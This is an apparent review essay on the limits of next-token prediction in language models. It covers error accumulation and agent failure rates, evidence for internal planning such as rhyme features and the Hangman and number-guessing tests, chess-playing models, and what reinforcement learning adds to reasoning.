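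Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake, because the history contains no errors until then. It makes recovery harder, which undermines the hopeful calculation with a 20% recovery rate more than it supports LeCun's formula. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with one correct output at each step. The share of entirely correct answers dropped steeply around a characteristic length, instead of following the smooth exponential curve that independent errors would produce. Self-conditioning can't explain this drop, because an entirely correct answer contains no earlier mistakes to influence the model. The chance of a first mistake at each step must therefore have risen with length.

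In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right, or because they worked out each turn afresh, without referring to earlier answers in their reasoning. Asking a model just to check its previous total gave mixed results, because the checks used up space and contained errors.

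Written reasoning also let models do longer tasks in one go. When asked for a total straight away, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers from the dictionary. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up to 120 numbers with an 80% success rate, Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432 and GPT-5 up to 2,176 (all are models from 2025). The task isolates execution well, though it is an odd test of a language model because a simple program would never make a mistake on it.

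Errors of this kind seem to occur in more realistic tasks too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents, which are language models that take actions with tools. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, a set of questions for assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

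### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a constant error rate to whole tasks. He used data from METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents. METR had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how often agents completed them. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to the length of task it completes half the time.

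If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task should square its success rate, and the task length it can complete 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life at 59 minutes and its 80% length at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. People did not fit this model as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate would put their success rate at 12 hours far below 20%, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

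He changed his mind in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task and s sets the time scale. When k is 1 the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every agent had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong. For an agent or person with a given half-life, the three values of k imply these success rates:

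| k | Task a tenth as long as the half-life | Task four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 93% | 6% |
| 0.6 (agents) | 84% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 31% |

This does not necessarily contradict the idea that errors accumulate. Agents that survive the early part of a task seem to become less likely to fail, but mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had warned in a footnote to his first analysis. Suppose that an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the rest, with a constant failure rate on each. It completes 72% of 10-minute tasks. If a single constant rate applied to all tasks, it would complete 26% of 40-minute tasks, but it actually completes 41%, nearly all of them easier tasks. The overall failure rate appears to fall even though it stays constant within each task.

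Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't show that the failure rate falls during a task, however precise the data. Running the same task repeatedly can give more information. If the failure rate is constant during a task, succeeding twice at a 10-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar 20-minute task. If the rate rises as a task goes on, the two short successes are more likely than the long one.

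Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence of a declining rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising rate. Results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising rate, but none of ten models did when the analysis used only tasks that METR had directly timed people on. The work is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the derivation, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are harder per minute, the results would look the same.

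Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that bears on LeCun's picture of errors as random slips. When an agent attempted one of METR's tasks several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the outcome depended only on chance and the task's general difficulty. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the particular agent can do the particular task at all.

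### A fresh position at every move

LeCun's formula also applies to a chess program that picks its moves without search, because it too acts in sequence. If it has a 1% chance of a losing blunder at each move, it has a 33% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Chess is in some ways less forgiving than writing, because a player who loses a queen to a strong opponent is unlikely to recover, so u in Ross and colleagues' analysis can be large.

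The difference is that a chess network receives the actual position at every move, correctly updated according to the rules of the game. A blunder makes the position worse, but the network's input still shows exactly where every piece is. The new position may be unlike those in the network's training data, a problem AlphaGo Zero largely avoided by training on positions from its own games.

A language model's input includes everything it has written. If it writes in the third line of a calculation that 14 plus 31 is 46, that false sum is part of its input for the fourth. The error is also evidence about the kind of writer whose text the model is continuing. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained on written game records are an intermediate case. A list of moves determines the position exactly, but it also shows how well each side has been playing, so an exact predictor would give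 a higher probability to mistakes by a player who has just made one.

Developers can give a language model something closer to a chess position. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only the most recent turns of the adding task, it kept going for longer because fewer of its old mistakes were in view. This works when the model needs only the latest total, much as a chess player needs little beyond the current position. It fails when the model needs a detail from the first page to write the last. An agent that writes software can rerun the tests and reread the files to get an accurate account of the program's current state, but a model writing a long argument has no similar way to find out that its second step was wrong.

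## Whether language models plan ahead while writing

A language model chooses each token using only its parameters and the text so far. One of Bill Benzon's readers similarly argued that AlphaGo's plan, if it has one, is contained in the board position. If AlphaGo placed a stone ten moves ago that supports a later attack, the stone is still there, and the program can work out its use again. The reader preferred to say that AlphaGo just picks the next move, well enough that its moves have good follow-ups.

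Text can hold a plan in the same way. Once the baker's key is in the flour tin, a model can use that detail later, even if a person wrote the opening. But this doesn't explain how the detail came to be written. If a model plans, something about the ending must influence its computation before it writes the words that lead there.

### What carries over from one token to the next

A transformer could carry a plan forward in its activations at earlier tokens, which stay fixed as the text grows. Programs usually store these activations and run the network's layers only for the newest token.

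However, the tenth layer at the new token can use only what the first nine layers produced at earlier tokens. Anything the network computes in its last layer can affect the next token only through the word it outputs.

The stored activations are also the same every time the same network runs on the same text. Randomness enters only when a program picks a token from the probabilities. Another of Benzon's readers proposed a test in which the user asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say only "Ready", then asks yes/no questions about the number. The activations at "Ready" could in principle contain a number, such as 37, but it would be 37 every time someone made the request in the same words.

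The reader predicted that the model would not choose a number at "Ready", and that different questions from that point could lead to different numbers. Researchers can test this by copying the conversation after "Ready" and asking each copy something different. This test answers someone else's objection that the issue is unscientific because nobody could tell the difference as long as the answers were consistent.

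### Secrets that models fail to keep

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had language models play Hangman, with the model thinking of a word and the other player guessing its letters. They stopped each game partway and copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject all the others. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose.

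Standard chat models failed regardless of size. Models that reason privately before answering lost the word they had chosen, because the usual chat interfaces discarded their reasoning between turns. Giving the model private notes that it could update and reread restored its consistency.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof, though it has a gap, that a model which sees only the public conversation can't do this. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The right answer is yes for "cat" and no for "car", but the model's answer depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases. This doesn't rule out a model that always picks "cat" for the same request, which would answer consistently. But the word wouldn't stay secret for long, because anyone who had played the model once would know it.

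Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran the number test on 17 chat and reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model picks its number before the question, the probabilities of a yes must add up to 1 across the ten questions. Seven of the models always said no, so their total was 0.

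One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to 1, mostly because it said yes to 7. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20, so the near match was probably a coincidence. Even a total of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number, because a model that exactly predicted honest players' answers would also reach 1 without choosing in advance. Copying the conversation is therefore the better test.

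In another of their games, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects in weight, hardness and so on. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%. The lack of a hidden object therefore can't explain most of its contradictions.

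These games show that chat models can't privately keep a choice that could have been different. Writing a story doesn't usually require this, because the model doesn't need to keep anything from the reader and can work out the same things from the opening again. The games therefore don't settle whether a model chooses its words to lead to a particular ending.

### Preparing for later tokens

Each term in a language model's training loss concerns a single next token, yet training also rewards the network for preparing for later ones. This happens because later positions use the activations from earlier ones. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ stands for the network's parameters as it uses them at position i, the training signal for the computation at position i is

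∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

Each term measures how a small change in the computation at position i would affect the loss at one position, and only the first term concerns the next token. Premise 2 is therefore only partly right about transformers. Developers score them one token at a time, but training adjusts the computation at each position to improve predictions of later tokens as well as the next one.

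In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why an earlier computation might help with a later token. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the network computes what it needs for the next token, and the result happens to help later too. Suppose a model has just read that a baker hid her key. Representing the key as hidden would be a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict that the next words will name a place and helps again when somebody finds the key. Working out at the same moment who will find the key would be pre-caching.

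Wu and colleagues trained some networks "myopically", keeping only the first term of the sum. A myopic network can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to help predict later tokens. The difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training shows how much pre-caching improves prediction.

The first experiment used a task designed to require pre-caching. The input is a series of random numbers, and the correct output is usually the current number. Occasionally, the correct output is instead a sum of ten sines, one calculated from each of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it does best by calculating each one when its number arrives. In one version, the sum was required only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never used. The ordinary network still learned to calculate them in advance, and its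 error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always outputs zero.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the smallest GPT-2's architecture from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of that benefit at this size.

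In the Pythia family of language models, the difference grew with model size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models prepare for later text in a way that small ones can't. However, they gave limited further training to models already pre-trained in the ordinary way, so part of the difference may come from larger models needing longer to adjust to the myopic method. The passages were also 64 tokens long, which is too short to test whether a model prepares for an ending several pages away.

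*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested why researchers can often predict a token several places ahead from a model's current activations. In Google's Gemma 2, features useful for the next token contributed more to such predictions than pre-cached features did, even though pre-caching would be a natural explanation. The paper presents this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the hypothesis that features useful for the next token also help with later ones.

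Both studies average over large amounts of ordinary text, so they could easily miss planning that happens only occasionally. Pre-caching also differs from planning, because the network that calculates sines in advance does not select an outcome or arrange steps towards it.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyme is a good place to look for planning because the writer knows, before starting a line, what its last word must rhyme with. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied rhyming couplets written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main example, as described in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025), the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break,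 before the model had written any of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

The change in wording before the rhyme is the important part. A model that wrote the line first and looked for a rhyme at the end would have kept "like a starving" and then been stuck. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, regard this as the first causal evidence of planning in language models, as earlier studies had mostly shown that researchers could read future words from the activations. (Ameisen was also one of the Anthropic researchers.)

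Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such readable information affects what a model writes by repeating an earlier experiment. In it, a probe used a model's activations at the end of a prompt to predict which animal would appear in the next sentence. The probe did well on some models. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model wrote the different animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences also did little to set up the animal they named, since a description like "small, curious" fits a fox but also many other animals.

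The couplet is one example, so it shows that planning can happen but not how often. Nainani and colleagues note that much of the research on planning uses only one prompt or a handful, because a thorough search takes so much computation. The small model they studied has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at each of 100 tokens would take about 42 million interventions for one prompt.

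The method can also miss some of the network's computation. To find features, researchers train an auxiliary model called a transcoder to reproduce the output of part of each layer, using only a few active units at a time. If the transcoder fails to reproduce the portion of the output that contains a plan, the plan won't show up. The resulting diagrams also take the network's attention as given, so they don't explain why it attended to one earlier word rather than another.

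### Planning and improvising

Nainani and colleagues set out criteria that researchers could apply to any model and task. For a feature to count as planning for a later token, it has to meet two conditions:

- It encodes the token. Passing the feature through the network's output stage puts that token among the highest-scoring ones.
- It influences the route. Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one other token on the way, and the later token no longer appears.

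They call it improvisation if a feature encodes the token but matters only immediately before the model writes it. They leave a case undecided if the token was already in the prompt or if suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense.

They applied these criteria to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. Given the line about the carrot, its instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes well, but no features met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where information about the sound seemed to combine with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it".

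The same model did plan when it wrote some computer programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which Python code expresses with "x[1]" because it counts from zero. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction, a feature for the "1" was already active, although the "1" itself came eight tokens later. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. Much like the queen sacrifice on d8, the comma was useful only because of what came after it, though the distance was much shorter and the code was very common.

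Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and couldn't classify the other 36. They found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised, and it could switch between the two within a task. A correct solution therefore doesn't show that the model planned. The model also sometimes planned for the wrong token, so planning doesn't guarantee success.

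### What changes with size

Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for the later word. They looked for both in five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The simplest test requires planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on examples that needed "an" rose with model size and passed 80% in the largest model.

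In that model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in examples the model had got wrong made "an" more likely. These changes hardly affected examples that needed "a", which the models wrote by default. Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the features favoured "an" directly, by strengthening them while holding the network's other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the network must pass the information through intermediate steps.

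A similar test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb before it.

Couplets were harder. The largest Qwen-3 model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but usually showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break caused it to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

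Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took the lines written with and without this change, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases. The change had altered the words in the middle of the line, but not in a way that prepared for the new ending.

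Researchers have found signs that language models plan a few words ahead. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened that feature while the model was continuing a children's story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Results like this were more common in larger models, but even in the largest, only about 10% of attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the word and led up to it.

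These results make it likely that larger models plan more, which may help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme and Gemma-2-2B did not. But the two models also differ in design and training. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that one aspect of planning, holding the information at a particular place in the network, appears only in models of specific sizes and architectures. Representing later words strongly was not enough to produce such a place.

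### Evidence from base models

Most of these experiments used models with further training after pre-training, so their results can't show what next-token prediction achieves alone. The secret-keeping tests used chat and reasoning models, and the rabbit example came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant. Wu and colleagues trained their text models only on next-token prediction, but their experiments measured preparation in general, not plans for particular words.

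Nainani and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also examined Gemma-2-2B before instruction tuning. This base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The comparison favours the tuned model, because the researchers had kept only tasks that the tuned model could solve. More usefully, they found plans in the base model too, including in tasks it failed.

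One such task was to calculate a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula contains the factor n + 2. Both versions of the model had features for the "2" before they reached it, but the base model also had features for a minus sign, which belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. Instruction tuning seems to have helped the model choose between plans it could already form.

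Hanna and Ameisen compared the answers of base and instruction-tuned models but did not trace features in the base models. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters wrote "an" correctly slightly more often than the tuned ones. On the sentences about dogs, only the tuned models learned to write "is" reliably. They attribute these results to the training data, because sentences that require choosing an article resemble ordinary text, whereas instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics.

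They suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason why planning develops so slowly. If a model favours "a" during training where the text has "an", it still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so failing to plan adds little to its training loss. A model that had to continue from its own "a" could not write "accountant" next without making a grammatical error, and they expect reinforcement learning on a model's own output to create more pressure to plan. They didn't test this.

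## What written reasoning and reinforcement learning add

General language models learn some chess as a by-product of predicting text, because their training data contain records of games. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues whatever text it receives. Given the list of moves in an unfinished game, it usually continued with a sensible next move. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who plays chess casually, found that it could beat him, whereas GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) tested several versions of GPT in hundreds of games against chess engines and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1750.

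The model had no picture of the board and wrote out no reasoning before it moved. In a test of 180 games, 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. At that rate, about one 40-move game in nine would contain an illegal move. One observer noticed that after the model blundered, it could often predict the reply that punished the mistake, and guessed that a little search would raise its rating past 2000. The chess network that Sandmann and colleagues studied had a similar weakness, as its evaluations often favoured a move that it didn't play.

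This is close to a test of next-token prediction without deliberation, although OpenAI had tuned the model to follow instructions. The model's training data probably helped a lot. OpenAI later disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, limited to players rated above 1800, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may well have learned from similar records.

For a while, newer chat models played chess much worse than the older model. Simon Willison (2024) describes the blogger Dynomight's theory that presenting the game as a conversation impaired an ability the models already had. With careful prompts, including three examples of a position and a legal move, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older model. A chat model's poor chess is therefore weak evidence about what it learned in pre-training.

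Models trained specifically on chess text can be stronger. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) reached a rating of 1788 by fine-tuning a language model on complete games, without reinforcement learning. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a version of Llama, Meta's language model, trained on chess. It also reports results for a small model by Adam Karvonen, trained on games in which a strong engine always played White. That model's estimated rating was about 2000 as White but 1301 overall, because it played much worse as Black.

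General-purpose models played chess poorly in 2025. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better than the average Chess.com player, whose rating is about 611. o3 also won the first chess exhibition in Game Arena, a series of contests between AI models run by Google's data-science platform Kaggle. According to Chessdom, the eight models in the exhibition received only text and had no tools or help avoiding illegal moves.

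By October 2026 general language models had improved considerably. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) compares a specialised model called Queen with two general models, OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini. Queen was rated 2697 on the Lichess scale, and its expected scores against the other two imply ratings of about 2070 for Sol and 2200 for Gemini. Each model played only 32 games, so these figures are rough, but both general models were rated well above 1800, and about four-fifths of Lichess players were below that level in 2023. Sol and Gemini ran at high reasoning effort, meaning they wrote at length before each move, so their ratings reflect play with deliberation, unlike gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1750.

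### More computation and a place to keep results

Writing lets a network carry out more steps in sequence than fit in one forward pass, because each new token enters the network again at the first layer. If a network with 50 layers answers immediately, a result can pass through at most 50 layers before the first token. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the chain can be up to 50,000 layers long. However, the last layer's results can reach later tokens only through the chosen token, and a choice from 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits.

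Suppose a model may write some working before it answers the puzzle in which some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 52 must add up to 97:

"Take 52, which leaves 45. 47 is too big. 38 leaves 7, and nothing fits, so drop 38. 31 leaves 14, which is on the list."

This is a search in which the model proposes candidates in writing, tests them, abandons one that fails and records what remains. When it has to write "yes" for 14, the first word of its answer, it can look up the solution a few words back. Writing lets the model match its computation to the difficulty of the problem instead of the length of the answer. It doesn't make the hardest puzzles easy, because with 60 numbers the working might have to be impossibly long.

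Written reasoning also lets a model choose the order of its steps. In the path-star task, a model could first write the path backwards, which models usually learned to do through next-token training, and then copy it out in the required order.

### One model that searches in two ways

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tested two ways of adding search to the same language model. In one, a separate program ran a tree search and used the model at each step. In the other, the model wrote out the search itself.

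The model is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch only on text about board games. For chess, the training text covered 3.1 billion positions with Stockfish's estimates for the legal moves. Given a position, the model writes a list of moves with an estimate of the winning chances after each, then names the best one. It can also write the position that results from a move, so a search program can use the model in place of the rules. On random boards unlike any in real games, the model got the new position right 99.6% of the time.

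The tree search was of the kind AlphaZero uses. Schultz and colleagues measured its effect in a tournament that included many versions of Stockfish.

| Simulations per move | Chess rating | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | not reported |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 12 minutes |

A lead of 286 points corresponds to an expected score of about 84%. The rating scale comes from games in which each engine has only a few minutes, and Schultz and colleagues warn that their searching program could never play that fast. The model was already strong without search, though "without search" needs qualifying here, as it did for Ruoss and colleagues' best network, because both score the legal moves before choosing one.

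For the second method, the researchers turned search trees into text and fine-tuned the model to produce them. In the position where White gives up the queen on d8, the model would first list White's most promising moves and their estimates. It would follow the queen move to the next position, list Black's only reply, and follow that reply to checkmate. It would then carry the result back to the queen move, examine the other candidates the same way, and finally name the best move. The model generates all of this token by token in one call, with no program directing the search.

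The model's play got stronger as it wrote larger trees, up to two moves deep with four candidate moves at each point. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of about 6,000 positions. In one published example, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out what would follow each of its three best candidates, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

Stockfish supplied the scores in the training trees, so the model didn't have to discover how to search or judge positions. But the same trained model played better when it wrote larger trees, so the extra writing itself improved its choice of move. In *Stream of Search* (2024), Gandhi and colleagues had trained a language model on searches written as text. Schultz and colleagues applied this idea to much more complex games.

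Written search is the most direct counterexample to the argument from Go. The model learned by predicting tokens and writes one token at a time, yet it compares alternative futures before it moves. It still needs search, as a critic can fairly point out, but the search does not have to be a separate component attached to the predictor.

Queen also explains its moves in ordinary language. Its developers distilled the results of search into it over seven rounds, which raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, although the fifth round lowered it by about 100 points. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* attributes the remaining gap between Queen and Leela to the difficulty of putting an expert's knowledge into words.

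### Rewarding the whole answer

Schultz and colleagues had an engine to show their model what a good search looks like. For most problems in mathematics or programming no such record exists, but a program can check whether the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning needs only that check. Instead of the probability of recorded text, it maximises

J = average of r(x, y), for answers y that the model itself writes to question x

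where r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this works in practice. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training procedure gives answer i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too fast. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

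Premise 2 no longer describes such a model's training. If the answer is right, a token that looked unpromising when the model wrote it gets the same credit as the rest of the answer. The training also doesn't use teacher forcing, because the model learns from its own attempts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered. The model still writes one token at a time when it is used.

DeepSeek applied this training directly to a base model, without first training it on human examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Over about 10,000 training steps, the share of problems in the 2024 AIME competition that the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Without being told to, it increasingly checked its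 work, tried other approaches and wrote "wait" before going back over a step. Training presumably reinforced these habits because they had appeared now and then in earlier answers, and the answers that contained them were more often right.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo more closely. It had the model divide its answers into marked steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to choose among possible steps, and trained a value model to judge unfinished answers. It then trained both models on the answers the search found and could repeat the process, using the same loop that made AlphaGo Zero strong.

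*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why the approach didn't work at a large scale. First, text offers far more continuations than a board game. DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Second, every choice in the search depends on the value model, and a model that can judge individual steps is hard to train, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the problem. Without one, the search doesn't produce better answers than the model already gives, so the training loop can't improve the model.

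The number of continuations can't be the whole explanation. With about 250 legal moves at each of 150 turns, Go has roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, but almost all of them are gibberish, and a good language model gives them hardly any probability. If only two tokens were plausible at each point, about 10³⁰⁰ answers would remain, fewer than the games of Go. AlphaGo's policy network narrowed its search in the same way.

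Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the kind of search used in chess and Go depends on visiting the same move many times. A language model will almost never propose exactly the same reasoning step twice. If a search tries 100 differently worded steps once each, every step gets 1% of the visits, and a network trained on those shares would learn nothing about which step was best. Treating single tokens as moves restores the repeated visits, but the search may then favour obvious, correct thoughts that bring it no closer to a solution.

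Jang also points out that a Go position has a definite value, whereas progress in a half-finished proof or a business negotiation is much harder to evaluate. Current training avoids this difficulty by treating a whole answer as one action and judging only the result.

Jang leaves open the possibility that tree search could work for language, and DeepSeek warns against concluding from its own failure that it can't. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports some success in using Monte Carlo tree search during the reinforcement learning of a small mathematics model (1.5 billion parameters). The model averaged 63% on a set of mathematical benchmarks, a record for its size, and its training took less than a fifth of the computing time needed by the method it was compared with. Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check the final answers.

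### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning might have taught DeepSeek's base model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might have made the model better at finding solutions it already produced occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right.

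Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training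 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses can inflate such figures, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a test of school mathematics, the base model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that it solved only rarely. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs that pass a full set of tests are even less likely to be guesses. Karan and Du got much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by changing how they sampled from base models, which points in a similar direction.

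Yue and colleagues measured whether a base model can solve problems within a few hundred attempts, using problems of a kind that pre-training covers well. They conclude that the base model sets the upper limit on what this kind of training achieves, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model could produce any possible proof given enough attempts, and they acknowledge that random typing would too.

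The result can be different on less familiar problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the problems in an artificial family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the model practically never wrote before. It doesn't compare a base model with a trained one, because this model had already been instruction-tuned.

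*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles these findings using models whose training data the researchers controlled. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do within 128 attempts only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. The formula for the advantage suggests why. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a success to reinforce about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 contains a success. Practice on slightly easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until they provide a training signal.

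A recent experiment supports Yue and colleagues' account when training is short and the material is easy. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and nearly a quarter of its individual attempts succeeded. Longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself, according to the paper.

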